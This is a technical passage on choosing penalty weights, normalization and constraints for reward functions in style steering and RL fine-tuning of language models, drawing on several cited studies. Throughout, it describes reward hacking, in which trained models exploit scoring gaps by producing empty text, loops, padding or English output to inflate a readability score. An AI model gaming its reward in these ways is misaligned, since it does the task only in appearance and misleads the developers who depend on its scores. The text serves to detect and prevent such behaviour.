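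They look for such traps by testing every part of the reward on specially written answers before training. In one test, some parts gave a middling score when they had nothing to compare, and an empty answer received a quarter of the total score. A check on reading order had a similar fault, because an empty list is always in order. Style rewards can easily share these faults, since a classifier may give an empty text a style score near 0.5, and penalties for repetition and incoherence have no words to count. Scoring an empty text, a fragment and a half-finished story takes minutes and would reveal the problem.

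Subtracted penalties can also become too strong during training. GRPO responds to differences in reward within a group, so a penalty's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. In one experiment, Rangapur and colleagues rescaled every part of the reward to vary equally, which gave the penalties as much influence as the scores they were supposed to protect. To avoid the formatting penalty, the model stopped using formatting marks. Its formatting score collapsed, and its overall score fell too. The researchers did not use that rescaling for the final model.

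### Multiply first, then average

To evaluate a steering setting, one needs a single number for many texts. The product should then be calculated for each text before averaging, because multiplying the averages can hide serious failures. Consider two systems, with coherence standing for 1 minus the incoherence penalty:

| System | Average style | Average coherence | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
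|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half stylish nonsense (1 and 0), half plain sense (0 and 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Every text moderately stylish and coherent (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first system never produces a text that is both stylish and coherent, but multiplying the averages makes it look as good as the second. The two methods differ by the covariance, which measures whether style and coherence rise and fall together:

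average of (S × C) = (average S) × (average C) + covariance of S and C

Here C is coherence. When strong steering adds style to some texts by making them incoherent, the covariance between style and coherence is negative, so the product of their averages is too high.

Subtraction can't distinguish the two systems, whether the penalty is subtracted from each text's score or from the average. The average of S − λP always equals the average of S minus λ times the average of P, so both systems get the same result at any weight λ. A veto applied to each text with a limit of 0.5 does distinguish them, because it rejects the first system's nonsense and leaves only its texts without any style, while every text from the second system barely passes.

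*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) multiplied a score for the wanted behavior by a score for coherence. The researchers steered a small Gemma model towards one of nine themes, such as weddings, anger or London, as it continued the words "I think". At each steering strength, they collected 256 continuations of 32 tokens each, and GPT-4o mini rated each continuation from 1 to 10 for behavior and for coherence. They averaged each set of ratings and rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1 before multiplying them.

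The paper's new method of building steering vectors averaged 0.36 at its best strengths. The older method of subtracting average activations reached 0.22, and steering directly with a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into recognizable concepts) reached 0.13. The new method may well be the best, but the scores don't show how many individual continuations were both coherent and on theme. If the methods differ in how often they lose one quality while gaining the other, multiplying the two scores for each continuation could change the gaps between the methods.

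Multiplying was still better than adding for this purpose. Without steering, the Gemma model scored 0 for behavior and 0.64 for coherence, so the product is 0. Robertson and colleagues use the mean of the two scores as their utility, which would give the model 0.32 for text that ignored the theme completely.

A product or harmonic mean of averages does expose a system that fails in the same way every time. Luo and colleagues compared their model with a system that looks up a real sentence in the target style. On restaurant reviews, 96.0% of the lookup system's outputs had the right sentiment, but their word overlap with human rewrites was only 2.9 out of 100. Its plain mean is 49.5, higher than that of a rival with 50.2 for sentiment and 27.9 for overlap. The harmonic mean gives a much fairer comparison, with 5.7 for the lookup system and 35.9 for the rival. But a harmonic mean of averages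 would still not reveal a system that fails at style in half of its outputs and at content in the other half. During training, Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the reward separately for each rewritten sentence.

Any score computed on one text at a time misses a loss of variety across texts, and averaging the products doesn't fix this. For example, at very high strengths, Chalnev and colleagues' London vector made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

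## How large should each penalty's weight be?

A penalty weight has to be large enough that a good text beats every degraded text the optimizer can find, but small enough that adding style still pays. Both limits come from comparing two texts. Let the good text have a style score S₁ and a total penalty P₁, and the degraded text S₂ and P₂. If all the penalties share one weight λ, the good text wins when

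S₁ − λP₁ > S₂ − λP₂

If the degraded text has the higher total penalty, this rearranges to

λ > (S₂ − S₁) / (P₂ − P₁)

For a good text to outscore a degraded one, the weight λ must therefore exceed the degraded text's gain in style score divided by its extra penalty. In the five-text example, the looping text C has 0.15 more style than the good text B and 0.70 more in penalties, so B wins only if λ is above 0.15/0.70 = 0.21. For B to beat the fragment D, λ must be above 0.12/0.75 = 0.16, and for B to beat the word salad E, it must be above 0.10/0.75 = 0.13. B therefore beats all three only if λ is above 0.21.

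The upper limit on λ comes from comparing B with the plain text A. B's style score is 0.16 higher, but its penalties are also 0.08 higher because stylized writing repeats itself a little more and is slightly harder to follow. At λ = 2, the extra penalty cancels the gain. Above 2, the optimizer does best by adding no style.

| λ | J for A (plain) | J for B (good) | J for C (loop) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
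| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | C |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.59 | B |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.08 | B |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.77 | A and B tie |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −1.62 | A |

Weights from 0.21 to 2 are usable, but not equally safe. At 0.25, B leads C by only 0.025 points, so a small error in the style score could reverse their order. B's lead over its closest rival is largest at about 0.4, where it beats both A and C by 0.13 points.

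If each penalty has a separate weight, each weight has its own lower limit. E differs from B only in style and incoherence, so the incoherence weight alone must exceed 0.13. D is mainly too short, so the shortness weight must exceed 0.15, or slightly more because D avoids B's small repetition penalty. A penalty can discourage style only if good stylized text also incurs it. Neither A nor B incurs the shortness penalty, so its weight has no upper limit here. The repetition and incoherence weights would have no upper limit either if their penalty-free ranges were wide enough to cover B. Widening a range is an alternative to fine-tuning a weight, but it also lets mild defects through.

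### Is it enough to raise the weight?

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users of AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, on setting weights. If AlphaEvolve ignores a penalty to get a higher total, Google recommends raising the penalty's weight "substantially". If that fails, it recommends adding an instruction that solutions violating the constraint are invalid whatever their score. When one part of the score dominates the others, Google recommends lowering that part's weight. It says calibrating the weights may take two or three trial runs.

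Raising the weight works well for a constraint that good solutions satisfy completely, such as a program's memory limit. Their penalty is 0, so no weight is too high. Raising it is riskier for style. In the five-text example, a developer who finds loops at λ = 0.2 can fix them by doubling the weight to 0.4. Multiplying it by ten brings it to 2, where plain text ties with good imitation, and multiplying it by twenty removes the style altogether. The loops disappear in all three cases, so the developer can't tell that the weight is too high by counting loops alone, and also has to check whether the style score still rises above the original model's.

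The written instruction can influence AlphaEvolve because a language model reads it before proposing changes. GRPO and a search over steering coefficients respond only to numbers, so they need a veto in the scoring program.

### Why a weight can fail after a successful pilot

The lower limit of 0.21 depends on which degraded texts the optimizer has found. A longer or better search may find one with a higher style score or a smaller penalty, either of which would raise the limit.

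For example, the optimizer might find text F, which makes the same point repeatedly in different words and has a style score of 0.96. If the penalties detect part of the problem and add up to 0.35, B beats F only when λ is above 0.18/0.20 = 0.9, so a weight of 0.4, which worked before, now selects F. If the penalties detect almost nothing and add up to 0.20, the lower limit rises to 0.18/0.05 = 3.6, which is above the upper limit of 2, so no weight selects B. The optimizer chooses F below about 2.6 and the plain text A above that. Changing the weight can't fix this, so the developer needs a better measure of repetition.

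A stronger optimizer may also find better imitations, which would widen the window again, but it may not find them as quickly as it finds new defects.

Failures can appear late in training. In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Each answer earned one point for being correct and one for being short enough. Under GRPO, the length score was nearly perfect after about 100 steps. Correctness fell at first and then recovered, but after about 400 of the 500 steps it began to fall again, and the longest answers grew sharply. *GDPO* attributes the problem to imprecise training signals, so the optimizer may not have found a new loophole, but a 300-step pilot would still have missed the failure.

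### A ceiling on the style score

Keeping the style score between 0 and 1 limits how much an optimizer can gain from any defect. B's style score is 0.78, so no text can exceed it by more than 0.22. At λ = 1, any text whose total penalty exceeds B's by more than 0.22 therefore loses to B, however strong the optimizer is. The second form of text F still beats B because its penalty is only 0.05 higher. The ceiling protects only against defects that the penalties detect.

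A reward model's score usually has no ceiling, so it can outweigh a fixed penalty such as the 0.5 points per fault described earlier. To prevent this, the developer can apply a function that flattens out at high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend the sigmoid function:

bounded score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))

Here r is the reward model's score for the new response, and r₀ is its score for a reference response to the same prompt. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. A response that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, 4 points higher gets 0.98, and 6 points higher gets 0.998. Increasing the lead from 4 points to 6 adds less than 0.02. No response can gain more than 0.5 over the reference, so a fixed penalty of 0.5 cancels the largest possible gain.

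Fu and colleagues tested the sigmoid on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which they trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A separate language model compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model, correcting for length. After one pass through the training prompts, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, and the one trained on sigmoid scores won 70.8%. A third model, trained on scores clipped to within one standard deviation of their running average, won none. This may be because the clipping ceiling could rise along with the scores. In another experiment, lowering a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking.

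The sigmoid mostly lengthened the period in which it was safe to stop training. The best version from each training run reached 70.5% with raw scores and 69.4% with sigmoid scores. Two other methods looked sound after one pass through the prompts but failed during a second, while the sigmoid held up. With GRPO, which has no critic, even raw scores caused no reward hacking in this setting, and the sigmoid helped only slightly. These runs had a KL penalty but no penalties for repetition or length. It follows from arithmetic that a ceiling prevents the score from outweighing such penalties, but the experiments did not test this.

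The sigmoid also shrinks the reward for real improvements once the score is high. At λ = 1, a better imitation that raises the lead from 4 points to 6 but adds 0.02 to the penalties gets a lower total score. The upper limit on the weight therefore needs to be checked again after any such transformation.

### Putting the terms on one scale

A score's influence depends on its range as well as its weight. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022) trained a model to change the sentiment or formality of sentences. They set the weights by hand to 2.0 for style, 1.0 for preserving content and 0.5 for fluency. The style reward runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the content reward from −1 to 1, so after weighting, each covers a range of 2 points, even though style has twice the weight. Fluency, which runs from 0 to 1, covers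 only half a point. Human raters judged the results better than the starting models on all three qualities, so rough weights can be good enough.

As the rescaling experiment with OCRia-1 showed, a term's influence under GRPO also depends on its spread within each group. GRPO adds up the terms, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages each text. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely each term correlates with it. For large groups and uncorrelated terms, the correlation is

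(standard deviation of the weighted term) / (standard deviation of the total)

If style scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.10 and repetition penalties have one of 0.02, a weight of 0.5 reduces the penalty's standard deviation to 0.01. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.995 with style but only 0.1 in magnitude with repetition, so the penalty has little influence even though its weight looks substantial.

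Ichihara and colleagues showed the consequences in translation into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, which varied more in the training run they plotted. Under GRPO, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English, and one such output scored 0.99 for readability. Average readability across the test set rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but a judge not used in training preferred the model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When they then divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, readability rose only to 0.69, but the judge preferred the new translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time.

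Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, use the same idea to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of several thousand words. Their reward has three parts:

- A length score is 1 inside a target range and falls on either side. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words.
- A writing score comes from a model trained on human preferences.
- A format score checks the output's structure and penalizes paragraphs with similar content.

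Wu and colleagues worried that the length or format score would dominate a plain average. They therefore normalize each score within its group, compute a separate advantage for each, and weight each advantage by one third. In their first setup, the writing and length scores both rose steadily, and the model's rating in comparisons with other models rose from 200 to over 600. The whole reward produced that gain, so the normalization may account for only part of it.

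GDPO also normalizes each reward separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues point out that ordinary GRPO loses information about the rewards as well as the balance between them. Suppose two answers are scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one point, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same pair of advantages if the second answer earns both points, because it divides by the larger spread. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case, so satisfying both goals has a stronger effect. On competition mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of answers with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO.

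*Two is better than one* (2026) compares normalizing each reward before adding them with adding them first, keeping everything else unchanged. The model's accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalized first, but drifted down from an early peak when they were added first.

The weights must come after the normalization. Multiplying a penalty by 5 also multiplies its standard deviation by 5, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. GDPO therefore applies its weights to the normalized advantages.

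Even then, a weight no longer has the meaning it has in the break-even rule. If w is the weight on a normalized penalty and the normalized style score has a weight of 1, the equivalent λ is

λ = w × (standard deviation of S) / (standard deviation of P)

The five invented texts have standard deviations of 0.11 for style and 0.38 for the total penalty, so w = 1 gives a λ of 0.30, which is inside the window. In a group of clean texts whose penalties have a standard deviation of only 0.02, the same w gives a λ of about 5.5. The optimizer would then accept lower style scores to remove trivial differences in repetition.

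Another problem is that normalizing within a group erases the difference between a slight defect and a serious one. If fifteen of sixteen stories have no penalty and one has a penalty of 0.01, that story's penalty is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, exactly as far as if it were 0.9. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) treats this amplification as useful for safety violations, which vary little but should still affect training. For stylistic defects, it is probably better to divide each term by a fixed standard deviation, measured once on a mixture of good and degraded texts. This makes the terms comparable and still penalizes a mild defect less than a severe one.

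### Reading the trade-off frontier

Changing a penalty weight moves the optimizer along the trade-off frontier, the set of settings that no other setting beats on both style and degradation. On a graph with the penalty on the horizontal axis and style on the vertical axis, all points with the same J lie on a straight line whose slope is the penalty weight, λ. The optimizer chooses the point on the highest such line. A larger λ makes these lines steeper, which moves the chosen point toward cleaner text with a lower style score.

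No weight will select some points on the frontier. When F has a total penalty of 0.20, B lies below the straight line from A to F, so either A or F has a better combined score than B at every weight. B is still on the frontier because it has more style than A and a lower penalty than F. A fixed limit on the penalty could select it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, studied chat models that learn to pad their answers. They trained many versions with different settings and plotted each one's win score against its average response length to find the frontier, the best score reached at each length. Comparing models at equal length prevents a judge's preference for long answers from deciding the result. A higher KL weight kept answers short but lowered the win score and left the model closer to its starting point. Clipping the reward helped at some thresholds, but a very tight threshold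 hindered learning. Subtracting a constant from the reward for each token improved the frontier. They found no simple rule for choosing all these settings.

ODIN achieved a better trade-off between quality and length by training the reward model to score length and content separately, then discarding the length score. This should remove the incentive to pad, so no length penalty needs to be weighted. However, ODIN failed in Fu and colleagues' Gemma experiments, where the trained model won no comparisons and its responses were about four times as long as the starting model's. Changing the reward model can help, but it doesn't make the penalties safe to remove.

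Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, measured a frontier closer to the subject here. They steered two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters towards six personas, including a humorous and a passionate one. A language model rated the persona's strength and the text's coherence from 0 to 100. The researchers varied the steering strength at several places inside each model, using 200 responses per persona and five repetitions. To compare places, they calculated

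average over c of (the strongest persona available with coherence of at least c)

where c runs from 80 to the highest coherence that all the methods can reach. A place that achieves a strong persona only by making the text incoherent therefore gets little credit.

For the humorous persona in the 7-billion-parameter model, steering the main stream of activations after a layer, as is usual, averaged 17.8. Steering only three attention heads, small components that combine information from different tokens, averaged 60.7. Across both models, steering the three heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered both strengthening and weakening a persona. No penalty weight could have produced that improvement while steering the main stream, because a weight only selects from the available settings. If every pilot gives either weak style or broken text, changing the steering method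 may help more than further tuning.

The choice of defect measure also affects the graph. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on a standard knowledge test changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six personas, even when the text had become incoherent. Perplexity did not track coherence reliably either. A frontier drawn with either measure could make a steering strength that ruins the text look almost harmless.

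### A procedure for choosing the weights

The following procedure combines the break-even rule with a small number of trial runs:

1. **Put the terms on one scale.** Convert the style score and every penalty to a range of 0 to 1, and record how much each varies on the same sample of texts.
2. **Collect degraded examples.** Run a short optimization with all the weights at 0 and keep the highest-scoring broken texts. Add a loop, a fragment, word salad and a paraphrased loop by hand.
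3. **Compute the limits.** For each prompt, compare the degraded texts with a good stylized text and the good text with a plain one. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, improve the penalties before going further.
4. **Run pilots at several weights.** For a window of 0.21 to 2, one could try 0.25, 0.4, 0.7, 1.15 and 1.9, which increase by roughly equal ratios.
5. **Plot the frontier.** Measure style and degradation on prompts that the optimizer never used, and discard every setting that another beats on both.
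6. **Choose with a held-out judge.** Have people, or a model that took no part in the optimization, compare texts from the remaining settings. Then train at the chosen weight for the full planned length.

The pilots should cover a wide range because small changes in a weight often have no effect. When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight on their length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong answers to hard problems stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its original level. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They explain that the model learns to keep answers short first, even at a reduced weight, because this is much easier than getting them right. The break-even rule may also explain such plateaus, since every weight between 0.21 and 2 selects the same text in the five-text example.

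When the researchers gave the length point only to correct answers, the share of overlong answers rose more steadily as they lowered the weight. With GDPO at full weight, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hard problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. In a style project, one could likewise award points for suitable length only when the text has enough of the wanted style.

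The exact weight matters less near the best value. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) combines a learned quality score with a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. At overlap weights of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, one measure of translation quality was 64.5, 66.1, 67.3 and 66.8. The best weight scored almost 3 points higher than no overlap term, and doubling that weight lost only half a point. Five pilot runs would probably have found a good value.

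Each new model needs its own pilot runs, because a penalty that is essential for one model may make no difference to another. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models under 48 configurations to turn written descriptions into business-process diagrams. A penalty for invalid diagrams was essential for a Qwen model, which otherwise tended to converge on a template, but made no measurable difference to a Llama model. Equal weights on the three kinds of quality consistently beat weights that emphasized one of them. Extra emphasis did not improve the chosen quality and sometimes made the model collapse into poor output. Diagrams are very different from prose, but the result makes equal weights a reasonable first pilot when the terms have similar spreads.

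The final comparison needs enough texts to distinguish the settings. With 200 comparisons between two equally good settings, chance alone moves the win rate by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so a 53% win rate is very weak evidence that one setting is better. Choosing the best of five pilots also favors whichever was luckiest. Google recommends checking the winner on data held back from the experiment. For a style project, this check should use new prompts and texts from the end of the full training run, since defects that appear late will be absent from the pilots. If the judge finds a new kind of degraded text, that text should be added to the collection of examples and the limits must be recalculated.

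## Can a fixed limit replace a penalty weight?

Instead of putting a price on each defect, a developer can set the largest amount of it that is acceptable. The optimizer's task is then:

maximize S, subject to Pᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every defect i

Here dᵢ is the limit for defect i. For loops, the penalty could be the share of outputs that loop, with a limit of 0.05. Loops don't lower the score while their share stays within the limit, but no gain in style can make up for exceeding it.

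A limit of "at most 5% looping outputs" is easier to justify than a penalty weight of λ = 0.4 because it describes a result. A developer can choose 5% by asking how many looping outputs users will tolerate, and anyone can check it by counting. If a new judge spreads its style scores more widely, the effect of the 0.4 weight changes, but the limit still allows the same share of looping outputs.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues for limits over fixed weights whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is accountability, since raising a limit from 5% to 8% openly lowers the standard, while reducing a weight from 0.4 to 0.3 looks like routine tuning. Using a limit can also require less training. In one experiment, finding a penalty weight that set about half of a neural network's parameters to zero took seven training runs, whereas a method that aims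 directly at the limit can do it in one.

### What a weighted sum can miss

As the discussion of the trade-off frontier showed, no weight will select some settings. Suppose a search has found three steering settings:

| Setting | Penalty P | Style S | J at λ = 0.2 | J at λ = 0.5 | J at λ = 0.6 | J at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
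| Strong | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

By the break-even rule, the medium setting beats the mild one only if λ is below 0.12/0.30 = 0.40, and it beats the strong one only if λ is above 0.23/0.30 = 0.77, so no value of λ selects the medium setting. As λ increases, the choice jumps from strong to mild at about 0.58. A limit of P ≤ 0.30 excludes the strong setting and selects the medium one.

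Ramirez and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the gap covers almost the whole range. The task is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε. The correct answer is x = arcsin(ε). Minimizing cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead gives π/2 for every weight c below 1, which ignores the limit, and 0 for every weight above 1, which gives up far more than the limit requires. They point out that a developer can't easily check for such gaps beforehand, because that requires knowing the frontier around the limit.

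### Limits on averages and on single outputs

A limit on the average penalty can still allow half of a model's outputs to be badly degraded. A model could use the mild setting for half of its outputs and the strong setting for the other half. Its average penalty would be 0.30, which is within the limit, and its average style score would be 0.775, higher than the medium setting's 0.72. An optimizer constrained only by the average will therefore select the mixture over the medium setting.

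A search that applies one steering setting to every prompt can't choose this mixture. Reinforcement learning can, because a trained model may write plainly in one response and loop in the next. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that this is a general property of problems with limits. The best model may have to choose its responses at random, whereas without limits at least one of the best models always responds to a given prompt in the same way.

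The remedy is to apply the limit to each output and cap the share of outputs that may exceed it. For example, at most 5% of outputs may have a repetition penalty above 0.30. The mixture fails this test because half of its outputs are above 0.30. The medium setting might fail too, since its average of 0.30 doesn't show how many of its outputs exceed that limit.

An optimizer can still use up the 5% allowance. If every medium output has a penalty of exactly 0.30, replacing one in twenty with a strong output raises the average style score from 0.72 to about 0.73. The rule also treats an output that slightly exceeds 0.30 the same as one that is nothing but repetition, so a veto is still useful for the worst outputs.

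Checking such a rule takes a fairly large sample. If 10 of 200 outputs loop, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. To be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, a developer would need to find at most 4 looping outputs in the 200.

### Adjusting the weight during training

A search over steering settings can simply discard those that exceed the limit. Reinforcement learning changes a single model little by little, so it needs a way to steer that model towards the limit. The usual method keeps the composite objective but adjusts the weight after each training step:

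λ becomes max(0, λ + η(P − d))

The step size η (eta) sets how quickly the weight reacts. With d = 0.05, η = 1 and λ starting at 0, a measured penalty of 0.35 raises λ to 0.30, and a second measurement of 0.15 raises it to 0.40. If the penalty then drops to 0.02, λ falls to 0.37. The maximum with 0 keeps the weight from becoming negative, because a negative weight would reward loops. In optimization theory, a weight of this kind is called a Lagrange multiplier.

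Many developers already use a fixed limit to set the weight of the KL penalty. In Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training raised the KL weight when the divergence exceeded a threshold and lowered it otherwise.

The developer now has to choose η instead of λ, but more values of η will work. Ramirez and colleagues compared the two on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed weights and as step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to within one percentage point of 70%, while none of the fixed weights did. At the target, the adaptive method classified 84% of cases correctly, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight. Adjusting the weight added about 5% to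 the training time.

If λ settles, its final value is roughly how much the style score would rise per unit increase in the limit. At λ = 2, for example, relaxing the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would raise the style score by about 0.02.

The weight may never settle, however. Suppose the adaptive rule chooses among the three steering settings, with a limit of 0.30 and η = 0.1. While the rule selects the strong setting, λ rises by 0.03 per step. Once λ passes 0.58, the rule selects the mild setting and λ falls by 0.03, so the rule returns to the strong setting. It alternates between the two forever and never selects the medium setting. Its average penalty is 0.30, so it produces the same mixture as before, spread over time.

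In this example, the final model may write plainly or loop, depending on when training stops. Moskovitz and colleagues likewise warn that the standard method doesn't guarantee that the final model and penalty weights settle at a solution, only that their averages over training do. In gradual training, oscillation can also suppress style for a while, because λ stays high after the loops disappear.

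Damping can help the rule converge. On the cosine example, the plain rule does not converge, but Ramirez and colleagues reached the correct answer at every limit they tested with a PI (proportional-integral) controller. The controller adds a term proportional to the current excess, so the weight starts to fall as soon as the excess shrinks. The strength of this term is another setting to choose.

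Noisy measurements also move the weight. If 5% of a model's outputs loop, 44% of groups of sixteen will contain no loops, and λ will fall after each of those groups even though the model hasn't improved. Measuring more outputs or using a smaller η reduces these fluctuations, but in the classification task, the five smallest values of η failed because the weight grew too slowly. To stabilize training, Moskovitz and colleagues kept the weights within a fixed range and made them respond mainly to recent measurements. Otherwise, a weight could stay high too long after the model had reached its limit.

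A limit can also be impossible to meet. If every version of the model loops in at least 8% of its outputs, a limit of 5% with η = 1 adds at least 0.03 to λ at every step, until the style score has almost no influence. Ramirez and colleagues regard a weight that never stops growing as a useful warning of this problem. Capping λ would stop the growth, but the model would still exceed the limit. Measuring the original model first is better, because it may already exceed the limit.

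### Penalizing only the excess

A fixed weight can reproduce a limit if the penalty applies only to the amount above it:

J = S − λ × max(0, P − d)

With d = 0.30, the mild and medium settings incur no penalty, and the strong setting has an excess of 0.30. The medium setting therefore has the highest penalized score at any weight above 0.23/0.30 = 0.77. The weight has no upper limit, as with any penalty-free range that covers the good text. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism.

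The weight λ must be large enough that exceeding the limit, even slightly, never raises the total score. For example, a setting that exceeds the limit by 0.01 and scores 0.05 higher on style than the best setting within the limit will come out ahead unless λ is above 5. But under GRPO, a very large weight can make differences in style count for little whenever some texts in a group violate the limit.

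The excess must be measured on the same quantity that the limit applies to. If loops are allowed in 5% of outputs, the excess is the share of looping outputs in a large batch minus 0.05. Scoring each looping text as 1 and subtracting 0.05 gives every loop an excess of 0.95, so loops are penalized even when they occur in fewer than 5% of outputs.

### A 5% repetition budget in practice

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used limits to choose steering settings for seven models. Its method, Behavioral Mode Axes, finds directions in a model's activations that run between two ways of acting, such as organizing a kitchen and improvising in it. The twenty pairs of behaviors concern decisions, advice and tasks rather than prose style, but the search has the same structure as one for style.

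For each model, the researchers searched for the layer and the pair of coefficients, one negative and one positive, that produced the largest difference in how often the model chose a given option, subject to two limits. Fewer than 1% of responses could be unparseable, meaning that the researchers' program could not tell which option the model had chosen. No more than 5% of responses at either coefficient could be loops, defined as responses of at least 30 words in which fewer than a quarter of the words were distinct.

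| Model | Coefficients tried | Selected layer | Selected coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5 to 5 | 8 | −2 and 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −10 to 10 | 22 | −5 and 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −50 to 50 | 11 | −20 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −70 to 100 | 21 | −40 and 60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −100 to 150 | 32 | −100 and 150 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −200 to 200 | 11 | −40 and 60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −200 to 200 | 20 | −140 and 160 |

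The same two limits were usable for every model, even though the selected coefficients differed by a factor of more than 50. Dividing each coefficient by the typical distance between the two behaviors in that model's activations reduced the differences to about a factor of two. This supports the argument that limits transfer between models better than raw settings do. For the largest Qwen model, the search selected both ends of the range, so stronger steering might also have satisfied the limits.

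Averaged over all models and behaviors, steering with the selected coefficients changed the share of responses choosing the target option from 21.3% to 9.6% in the negative direction and 82.7% in the positive direction. Only 0.10% of the steered responses were unparseable. The limit on unparseable responses mattered because some early layers seemed to give strong control only when steering in one direction broke the text. The results don't show how much the repetition limit contributed, since they come from settings that satisfied both limits.

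The definition of a loop is also lenient. A sentence of ten different words can appear four times in a row without counting as a loop, because exactly a quarter of the 40 words are distinct. The researchers measured looping on the same sample of responses as the main results, so the rate on new prompts could be somewhat higher than 5%.

### Aiming for a score instead of maximizing it

A developer can also set a target for the style score itself. Moskovitz and colleagues developed this approach for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a model to maximize a reward model's scores. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to reply in everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose as the reference, such as asking a question. Instead of human ratings, they used other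 automatic measures of text quality and variety.

When the researchers trained on either reward alone, the quality measure first rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point because the reward is no longer a good proxy for quality beyond it. Their best method used adaptive weights to hold each reward at its proxy point while keeping the model as close as possible to the original. It scored higher on the quality measure than ordinary training with fixed weights, and it stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. A version that maximized the rewards up to the proxy points did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

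Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Finding each proxy point separately also gave worse results, because the two rewards influence each other. The researchers used ten preliminary runs to find the targets, the same number they allowed for tuning the fixed weights. They later searched for the targets within a single run, but still needed the quality measure to guide the search. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward model and also relies on a more trusted "gold" model to find the proxy point. For style, human readers could provide that judgment, but this would be expensive.

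Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take the target from human writing instead. For each prompt, the model's reward is

−(score of the model's text − score of a human example)²

The reward is highest when a text's score matches the human example's, so scoring far above it earns less. The researchers first tested this by scoring text on its probability under a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Maximizing that score produced repetitive text with an average log-probability of −0.19 per token, a perplexity of about 1.2. Aiming for the human examples' scores instead produced an average within 1% of theirs. A judge model's naturalness rating for this text was 0.32 out of 1, up from 0.20 before training but still low.

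Their next test, which rewarded positive movie reviews with a sentiment classifier, is closer to a style task. Maximizing the classifier's score produced nearly perfect scores, but naturalness fell almost to 0. Aiming for the scores of real reviews avoided this collapse. The model's naturalness was about the same as after training it to imitate those reviews, and it wrote positive reviews more reliably.

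The method can also control length. In a summarization task, human summaries averaged 40 tokens, but the trained model's averaged 138. When Rita and colleagues added a second target for length, the average fell to 39, compared with 50 for the best hand-tuned length weight. Their method doesn't avoid weights completely, because it puts the two rewards on a common scale and adds them, which weights them equally.

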